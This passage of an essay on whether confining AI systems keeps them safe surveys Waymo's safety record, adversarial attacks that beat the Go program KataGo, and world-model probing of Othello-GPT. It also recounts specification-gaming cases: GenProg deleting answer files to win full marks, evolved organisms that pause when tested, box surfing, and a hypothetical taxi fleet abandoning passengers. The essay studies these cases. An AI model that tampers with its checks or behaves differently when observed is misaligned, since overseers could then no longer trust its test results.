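The IIHS results vary more by city than Waymo's. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. These figures include crashes without injuries and cover earlier years, so they do not contradict Waymo's table. The benefit seems to be larger for injury crashes than for crashes in general. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

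Infobae reports that some critics object to the human benchmark because it includes old cars and distracted drivers. A new car with automatic emergency braking might account for much of the difference. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed part of this objection by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. The taxis had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury than people driving recent models. This comparison removes the advantage of a newer car, but not that of a driver who is never drunk or looking at a phone. For a passenger choosing between a taxi and the average driver, that second advantage is part of what makes the taxi safer.

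Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to estimate its death rate reliably. At the US average of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, that distance would bring only about three deaths, so one bad crash could change the estimate completely. Waymo also has no data on human mileage by hour, so it cannot adjust for the greater danger of driving late at night. The human benchmark includes crashes during storms when Waymo suspends service.

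Crash reports also omit many problems. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. There was no collision, and such delays rarely appear in the federal data. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary figures can serve as publicity and understate rare situations and traffic jams. He is right that the crash rate is a poor measure of how the cars behave in unusual circumstances, because these make up so little of the mileage.

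### Dark traffic lights, school buses and flooded roads

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, as human drivers should, and the company says they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Cars waiting at junctions made the traffic jams worse, and Waymo suspended the service.

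The confirmation procedure depended on few requests arriving at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars each send a request every two hours and that each request takes a minute to answer. That makes 400 minutes of work an hour, enough for about seven people. Now suppose a blackout affects a third of the cars, and each of those sends a request every five minutes. Those cars alone create about 3,200 minutes of work an hour, enough for more than fifty people. A procedure that can handle separate problems can fail when one cause affects many cars at once.

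Waymo responded with an update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they hesitate less. It did not try to make the power supply more reliable.

The school-bus cases are different because the surroundings were normal. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and federal regulators opened an investigation. The school district in Austin counted about twenty violations, some of them after Waymo had updated the software in November. Typically a car slowed or stopped, then drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading children. In December Waymo issued a recall of about 3,000 vehicles, which it carried out through another software update.

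Every American city has school buses, and Waymo's engineers had certainly thought of them. They assumed the software would recognise the buses' signals and keep waiting, but it did not do so reliably. A system can handle a situation badly even when its designers anticipated it. The low overall injury rate would not reveal this problem, because a car can pass many stopped buses before it encounters a child.

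As with the buses, Waymo later had to update its software to stop cars from trying to drive through flooded roads, according to techyes' *Google waymo* (2026), a collection of news items. A map can show a flooded road's lanes entirely correctly even though the lanes are impassable.

The blackout shows why it would have been difficult for Waymo to avoid these failures by describing the domain more carefully. If the engineers had made working traffic lights one of the conditions, a car at a dark light would have been outside its domain and would have had to reach a stable, stopped condition. That is sensible for one car with a fault, but when hundreds of cars do it in a blackout, they cause the jam that occurred. If the engineers had left the condition out, the cars would have had to be good enough to drive through the blackout. A fuller description helps only if the car also has something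 safe to do when the description stops being true. Whether stopping is safe depends on how many other cars are stopping and who is waiting behind them, such as an ambulance crew.

### How the domain has grown

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. In November 2025 it began to take passengers on motorways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports over 14 million trips that year, more than three times as many as in 2024. The company started driving in Denver and Detroit in 2025, partly to prepare for winter, but its published safety figures cover only cities without appreciable snowfall. Those figures also compare crash rates on surface streets only, so they are weak evidence of how safe the cars are on motorways.

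Changes to the roads themselves contributed very little to Waymo's expansion. The company still needs a map, a depot, staff and often a permit for each new city, but it uses largely the same driving software everywhere. That software includes neural networks that learn from recorded and simulated driving, and Waymo's fixes after the school-bus and flooding cases were changes to it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the expansion came from better learned driving and how much from mapping and hand-written rules.

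This is awkward for Floridi's 2019 forecast, which tied the spread of driverless cars to enveloped roads. He considered an autonomous shuttle plausible at an airport, where conditions are highly controlled. But the driver of his village's school bus had to cope with countryside, snow, and places without signals or satellite coverage. Floridi thought people were most unlikely to envelop such conditions, though he added "mind, not impossible".

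This prediction about the village has held up well. Waymo operates in large cities with little snow and still doesn't offer a rural school bus. City taxis fall between Floridi's two examples, and they arrived without the controlled surroundings of an airport. He also expected engineers to rethink vehicles and roads together and to remove the driver's seat, but Waymo built its service on ordinary Jaguar cars that kept the seat, steering wheel and pedals.

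A defender of the forecast can reasonably reply that the map is the envelope, but then a village is not so hard to envelop, because mapping it is much cheaper than rebuilding its roads. The remaining obstacles are snow, poor mobile coverage and too few passengers to pay for remote assistants. Snow is mainly a problem of driving skill, and the lack of passengers is a problem of cost, which Floridi counts among the limits on enveloping. His trade-off, in which more capable machines need less preparation, describes Waymo's history better than his examples do.

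Confinement works in the sense that the cars have kept to their areas. But Waymo keeps enlarging those areas because each extension brings customers, and regulators have allowed it. A safety record from Phoenix in 2020 would be weak evidence of how safe a passenger is on a Los Angeles motorway.

### Whether a taxi has exploited its specification

The blackout, the buses and the floods all look like errors. In the blackout and the floods, conditions differed from those the designers had prepared for. With the buses, the software mishandled a fairly rare situation inside the domain. None of these cases resembles the warehouse robot that blocks a fire door because that earns the best score. They therefore support a modest version of the safety claim, that in a well-tested domain the remaining failures may be mostly errors near its edges, which engineers can find and repair one at a time.

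Driving past a stopped school bus saves time, so the bus cases could reflect a fault in the planner's scoring. That would be the fault if the planner recognised the flashing lights and went anyway because the scoring penalised waiting more than passing. If it misread the lights or lost track of them, the fault would be in perception. Waymo said that in the Atlanta case the car was leaving a driveway partly blocked by the bus, and that the lights and stop arm were not visible from there. This suggests a perception error in Atlanta, but it doesn't show which fault caused the Austin cases, in which cars stopped first and then moved off.

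A traffic jam in Atlanta may come closer to exploitation. techyes reports that empty Waymo cars overwhelmed a neighbourhood and blocked a cul-de-sac. Possibly, the software that positions waiting cars sent them to a quiet street because it was cheap to use and close to customers. Each car's position would then have been good by the software's measure, even though the cars together caused problems for residents. This is speculation, and an ordinary routing bug could produce the same jam. If this explanation is right, though, the problem came from the software that manages the fleet, which has far more freedom than the software that drives one car.

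Driving a single car gives an optimiser little to exploit. Under J3016, the driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but excludes choosing destinations and scheduling trips. The passenger picks the destination. Most of the car's plans cover a few seconds and affect only the space around it. Its designers can measure collisions, distance from other road users, traffic violations and progress along the route, and such measures are close to what people want from a driver. In the warehouse, by contrast, counting the shelves cleared did not show where the shelves ended up.

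A taxi that found a useful trick would also have to use it in front of passengers, police officers and people with phones, which is how the bus violations came to light. Waymo approves each version of the software before releasing it, so a car does not learn new tricks on the road by trial and error.

The same approval process limits what we can learn about optimisers from the road record, because the public record covers only behaviour that wasn't removed before deployment. A car scored only on avoiding collisions would do best by staying parked, and its designers would notice that long before it carried a passenger. If training produced subtler ways of exploiting the score, engineers presumably removed many of them in simulation.

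## Go and Othello: games whose rules are complete

Board games are the purest prepared domains. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A short set of rules defines the legal placements and the scoring, so nothing like a dark traffic light can turn up. Go programs also have a fuller record than driverless taxis, because researchers publish the games in which the programs fail.

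Complete rules have a safety benefit. A Go program's only output is a choice of move, and a separate referee program that tracks the board can refuse any illegal move. If the referee has no bugs, the worst the Go program can do is lose, whatever it has learned.

The rules do not guarantee good play, however. Engineers could check a simple warehouse robot by going through all 4,800 of its states, but Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so designers can test a program on only a tiny sample of them.

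### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose moves

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. A program could never try every sequence of moves in Go, since a player often has more than 200 moves to choose from. AlphaGo therefore used two neural networks to guide its search. A policy network gave each move a probability, so the search could concentrate on promising ones. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, so the search didn't have to continue to the end of the game.

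The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds up a tree of possible continuations by repeating three steps:

1. Start from the current position and follow moves that the policy network favours, that have scored well so far, or that the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree and estimate the chance of winning there. (AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game.)
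3. Use this estimate to update the average score of every move on the path.

After many repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals would normally have played closer to the edge, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. Its search still rated the move highly, and AlphaGo won the game.

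Move 37 was a welcome surprise of the kind Carlsmith describes. DeepMind's engineers had permitted the move without foreseeing it, and it helped AlphaGo win the game.

Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo had assigned a very low probability to his move 78, and it replied badly. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning did not reflect the mistake until about eight moves later.

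AlphaZero, the successor, learned without human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, DeepMind's 2017 paper, reports that the program went from random play to a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. During training, the policy network learns to imitate the moves the search selects and the value estimate learns to predict who wins, so the next search starts from better guesses. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's work, describes AlphaZero's style as unconventional by human standards.

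*Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. This supports the case for confinement, because the trained player is useless outside its game. But the training method is much more general. DeepMind could apply it to another game by supplying the new rules and training a new network.

### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

KataGo, a free Go program that works much like AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, specifically to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly.

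The adversary started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it started to win. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program that trains by self-play predicts its opponent's moves with its own network.

The first successful attack exploited how a game of Go ends. Play stops when both players pass, and human players then agree which stones are doomed and remove them. KataGo trained under rules for computer Go that have no such agreement, so an empty area counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones alone. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed while those stones were still there. The adversary then passed too and won under the computer rules, though human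 players would have awarded the game to KataGo.

This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but lost all 1,000 games after the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early.

A new adversary trained against the patched KataGo found a more serious weakness. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring if it responded in time, but for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. Often the estimate falls sharply only one move before the capture.

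Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games to the new adversary. With 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans, it still lost 95.7%. More search helps, but it is not a practical defence. The unpatched version lost 82% of 50 games with a million steps per move and 72% of 50 with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

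The adversary itself loses to amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's and focused on one opponent's weakness.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. He was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. On a public server, he also beat a top-ranked KataGo program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. People have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs, which share the weakness.

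KataGo was playing to win, so its failure was an error. Unlike the warehouse robot's collision, this failure happened in surroundings that exactly matched the designers' description. Self-play probably caused this weakness. Although the rules of Go can generate every legal position, a program that practises against itself mostly meets positions that its own style of play produces.

The adversary could also learn KataGo's habits, which are not in the rules of Go. Even complete rules for what an opponent may do don't describe how it will respond. Spoofing on electronic exchanges also depends on how other traders respond, which the exchange's rules don't specify.

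KataGo had been in public use for about three years before Wang and colleagues published the attack, and they knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. Its good record against ordinary opponents was genuine, but it was little evidence of how KataGo would fare against an optimiser searching for a way to beat it. This is less worrying for a warehouse robot that has no opponent than for a trading program.

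### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they alternately trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary and trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each defended program lost to newly trained attacks:

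| Defended program | Attack | Search steps per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
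| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier position. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Having the complete rules did not ensure that KataGo accounted for their consequences.

The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against, and the separately trained attack also did very poorly when KataGo searched more. But the defences did not generalise from one ring to another. KataGo had to learn new variants separately, whereas human players barely notice the differences between the rings and find them all about equally easy to defend against.

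Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But in the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. The win rates apply to versions from 2022 to 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

Tseng and colleagues infer that robustness will be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications than in Go. This inference is reasonable for applications where someone is looking for weaknesses. But engineers can simplify many confined systems enough to check every state, which they can't do with Go.

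### A board learned from lists of moves

The Go experiments studied a program mainly through its play. Researchers have used Othello, a simpler game, to examine what a network learns internally. Players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player can therefore tell which moves are legal only by keeping track of discs that may have changed colour many times.

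In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves. They treated each of the 60 playable squares as a word and each game as a sentence, and trained the model to predict the next word. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board, or tell it which squares were neighbours. Most of their tests used a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

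On new games, the top prediction of this model, Othello-GPT, was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate was still 0.02%.

The researchers then looked for a representation of the board in the model's internal activity. As Othello-GPT processes a game, each of its eight layers produces a list of numbers. They trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to determine from one layer's list whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when trained on an untrained network's activity, so most of the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

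But a network can contain information without using it. To find out whether Othello-GPT used the board, Li and colleagues altered its activity in the middle of a calculation. Suppose a square is white and they want the model to proceed as if it were black. They repeatedly adjust the activity x by

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The formula moves the activity in the direction that reduces L fastest, until the probe reads the square as black. They repeated this in the later layers too, since those layers would otherwise partly restore the original board.

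They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that can arise in a legal game, the average number of wrong predictions fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially strong evidence because Othello-GPT could not have memorized moves for those positions.

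Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe to recover the board well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a simple linear probe works, and researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a vector.

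Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as compelling evidence that a language model can keep an internal model of something outside it.

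Othello-GPT supports the second step of the argument against confinement, that systems learn the regularities of their surroundings. The theorem that general agents contain world models applies only to agents with many goals, but Othello-GPT learned to represent the board while training on a single narrow task.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT may not compute its board the way a person would. Researchers who traced its individual units found one that roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers only that part of the board, and it is sometimes wrong because B4 or C4 may belong to the other player. Later layers then correct the result.

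Other units activate on particular patterns that make a move legal, and some respond mainly to how far the game has progressed. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT combines many such rules, though they could not exclude the possibility that it might also use a single compact method.

This does not show that the probes were wrong, because a large collection of local rules can produce a nearly correct board, which later layers can use to choose moves. A network with eight layers may also have no simpler option, because it cannot finish one board, store it and update it after the next move, as a person does. But local rules make the model's reliability harder to predict, since a rule that works in one corner of the board may have no counterpart in another.

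### Good predictions from a poor map

A model can predict legal moves well without having a good model of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game played on a rack with seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs. Players drop discs into any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are so rarely full.

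Vafa and colleagues therefore use two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow the continuations that distinguish them.

The researchers applied the tests to models trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Nearly every next turn the models predicted was legal, and one model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from a model's routes contained impossible streets and flyovers that do not exist.

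They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and one on random games. The table gives the score on the same-state test, where 1 is perfect, and the share of routes or games that remained legal when the researchers replaced some of the model's choices with random legal ones:

| Training data | Same-state score | No replacements | 1% replaced | 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
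| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The Othello model trained on random games passes, which supports Li and colleagues' main finding. The model trained on championship games learned from a narrow selection of sensible play, and it fails soon after a game departs from that kind of play. The two models learned very different things, even though all the games they were trained on followed the same rules.

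The results for the Manhattan model trained on random routes are harder to interpret, because it fails the same-state test half the time but handles detours very well. An incoherent map may therefore do little harm in practice, at least until detours become very frequent.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested chess models with a method closer to the attack on KataGo. They trained 24 models on lists of chess moves, then had an adversary play legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. Models trained on the largest collections predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. Yet the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained by standard next-move prediction on ten million random games.

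A similar model trained on 16 million human games did much better when games began with openings from its training data, failing in just under 40% of them. After 60 random opening moves, it failed in 86%. Training on random games, which helped a lot in Othello, did not prevent failure in chess.

Balogh and Jelasity also question whether the models use the boards that probes recover. When one of their attacks forced an illegal move, the recovered board usually showed that the move was illegal. They conclude that in most of their models the recovered board does not cause the prediction. However, they probed the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues intervened from the middle of the network onwards. A model might use its board in the middle layers and still carry a copy at the end, where changing it would have little effect.

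By 2026 few researchers doubted that a network can learn to represent a board from lists of moves. They still disagree about how often that representation is coherent and how far it controls what the model does. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) repeats the warning that accurate next-step predictions can mislead people about whether a model has captured the underlying state. Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest that inspecting a model from inside can also mislead, because a probe can show a correct board just as the model makes an illegal move.

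## Simulated worlds and evolved hardware: solutions the designers did not foresee

The rules of a board game are short enough that players know every immediate effect a move can have. Programmers also write all the rules of a simulated physical world, but those rules must cover forces and collisions among objects of many shapes, and nobody works out everything they permit. An optimiser that searches such a world for long enough can find uses for the rules that the programmers never considered. Researchers have seen this since at least the 1990s. The systems in the early experiments were small and did no damage, and researchers can usually see exactly how each solution worked.

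### Hide-and-seek

At the AI company OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around an arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps and some fixed walls. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

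The agents could only push or turn themselves, grab a nearby object, or lock an object so that the other team could not move it. After the preparation phase, hiders scored 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The two teams learned by playing against each other, and six strategies appeared one after another. The figure for the sixth comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

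| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together and lock them to make a fort |
| About 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride to the fort on top of a box |
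| About 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box. The simulator let agents grab a box while standing on it, and push themselves even when they were not touching the ground. By doing both at once, a seeker moved the box along underneath itself and could look over the walls of the fort. The researchers called this "box surfing". They had written the rules for pushing and grabbing, but had not foreseen that an agent could combine them this way.

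OpenAI wrote in its post about the project that the agents also used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". The technology publisher Packt lists several. Hiders exploited faults in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, if the researchers set no penalty for leaving the arena, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

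Whether box surfing was specification gaming depends on what the researchers wanted. Baker and colleagues were hoping for skills that would matter in the physical world, where a rider on a box has nothing to push against, and they list surfing among the unwanted behaviours that future simulators should prevent. If they had only wanted seekers to find hiders, surfing could count as a welcome surprise, like AlphaGo's move 37, because it worked extremely well.

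Some of the results favour confinement. When the researchers varied the arena less from game to game, fewer strategies appeared, and some were less sophisticated. The agents' skills also transferred poorly. On five new tasks in the same simulated world, agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than both comparison groups on three tasks and slightly worse than one of the groups on each of the other two. One of the tasks they learned more slowly was building a shelter, which they had done in millions of games.

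### An oscillator that was a radio

Box surfing relied on unrealistic physics, so a better simulator would have prevented it. *The evolved radio and its implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a similar surprise in real hardware, where the physics cannot be wrong. Bird and Layzell were trying to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steadily alternating signal.

Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which tests a set of candidate designs, copies the ones that score best, makes random changes to the copies, and repeats the process. Each candidate was a way of connecting transistors on a real circuit board. One of them worked as a radio. It picked up an alternating signal from a nearby computer and output that signal instead of generating its own.

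Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) describes a circuit that evolved into a radio although no one had supplied an antenna. After exhaustive testing, the experimenters found that a long track on the circuit board was acting as the antenna. Designers treat a track as just a connection between two components, but any length of metal responds to radio waves. The score depended on the output signal, not on where the signal came from.

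Bird and Layzell attribute the result to three features of the experiment: they built and tested the circuits in a real environment, they did not restrict the components to specified roles, and the components responded to many kinds of influence. They argue that the result would be very hard to reproduce in a simulation. A simulated circuit cannot pick up radio waves unless a programmer has included them. Simulation therefore limits what an optimiser can find, provided the finished design also stays in the simulator.

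*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip to distinguish between two frequencies. After 5,000 generations the chip did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory. When he disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because those parts had been affecting the circuit electromagnetically.

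Both circuits were fragile. Thompson's depended on the room temperature, and the radio would have stopped working if somebody had switched off the computer. This fits the capability claim, since each worked only in the surroundings where the search took place. But those surroundings included things the designers had left out of their description, and the search had produced circuits that relied on them.

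### Tests, target files and a disabled gripper

Thompson's chip is one of 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues selected from 90 that researchers submitted. They call the collection "greatest hits", so it can't be used to estimate how often such things happen, but it describes in some detail how people's precautions failed.

GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by making random changes and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the test accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One candidate program deleted those files. With nothing to compare, the scoring software then gave every candidate full marks.

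The GenProg candidates could alter the files that the scoring software relied on, whereas a Go program can only choose moves. In this case, ordinary engineering solved the problem, as the safety claim predicts. The researchers improved the tests or prohibited certain actions, and GenProg eventually produced working repairs.

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. The ones that copy fastest become the most common, but Ofria wanted to prevent any increase in copying speed so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

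Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Organisms could still speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and now some evolved to perform them only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and eliminating any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

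Some mutants happened to respond to the test inputs by stopping, and the researcher's test removed their competitors. No organism was trying to deceive him. An engineer who tests a learning system and keeps only the versions that pass is also selecting for whatever passes the test, which may not be good behaviour in use.

In the third case, researchers were using an evolutionary algorithm to find many different ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They disabled the gripper so the arm could not open or close it, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. But the algorithm found movements that struck the box in just the right way to force the gripper open, which let the arm hold and carry the box. Designers often try to make a prepared domain safer by taking away a command, but this works only if no combination of the remaining commands has the same effect.

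### When a score leaves something out

These experiments show that an optimiser can exploit what a score omits, but not how much harm this does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse that harm in a mathematical model. They describe the world by a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). People would like more of each attribute, so increasing any one of them raises the true value U(s).

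Resources are limited, which the model represents as the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully used, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute sᵢ has a minimum value bᵢ. The designers give the system a proxy objective that rises with J of the L attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the rest.

By the first theorem, if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

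For example, suppose three goods share a budget of 12, none can fall below 0, and the true value is the sum of their square roots. The proxy counts only the first two goods. Starting from an even split, the optimiser moves the third good's share to the other two:

| Amounts of the three goods | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
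| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The proxy rises from 4 to 4.90 while the true value falls from 6 to 4.90. Halfway through, the proxy has made more than half of its gain, but the true value has fallen by only 2%. The last unit of the third good accounts for about 72% of the total loss. This matches Carlsmith's point that a proxy may be a good guide until a system optimises hard for it.

Optimising an incomplete proxy isn't always harmful. If the whole budget starts in the third good, the optimiser raises the true value from 3.46 to 4.90. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their first theorem does not establish harm.

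Their second theorem shows that, for any value someone names, an optimiser given an incomplete proxy will end at that value or worse if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every level of value u, the set of affordable states worth at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state remains affordable and worth at least u. The second is that the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough for the value named. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxies.

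Suppose the third good in the example can fall below zero, as a bank balance can, and each unit below zero subtracts 1 from the true value. With a floor of −20, the optimiser chooses (16, 16, −20), which gives a proxy of 8 and a true value of −12. With a floor of −60, it chooses (36, 36, −60), which gives a proxy of 12 and a true value of −48. The loss grows without limit as the floor drops, because each extra unit of the first two goods adds less value than the one before, while each unit taken from the third subtracts the same amount. If the true value were the sum of the three amounts, every split of the budget would be worth 12. The compactness condition would then fail, and ignoring one good would not reduce the true value.

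Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by making one of its assumptions false. In a prepared domain, they may be able to list every attribute that matters, or install a barrier that raises the lowest level an attribute can reach. The system may also be unable to affect many attributes. A Go program, for example, cannot improve its position on the board by making the building less safe. The model assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources, which is more plausible for a system that runs an economy than for one that moves shelves.

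Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The first is for the system to leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy ignores, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. The rule that a warehouse robot never lowers a shelf beside the fire door does this for one attribute, but they expect this to be hard for a large and unknown set. The second is for a person to revise the proxy at regular intervals, which works if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the system might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

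### Strategic misalignment

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, also think that optimisers find unforeseen solutions. They imagine a fleet of driverless taxis that earns a reward for avoiding accidents, driving at the legal speed and giving a smooth ride. One day all the cars stop. The passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off at exactly the legal speed. The designers had forgotten to specify that people should be able to use the service.

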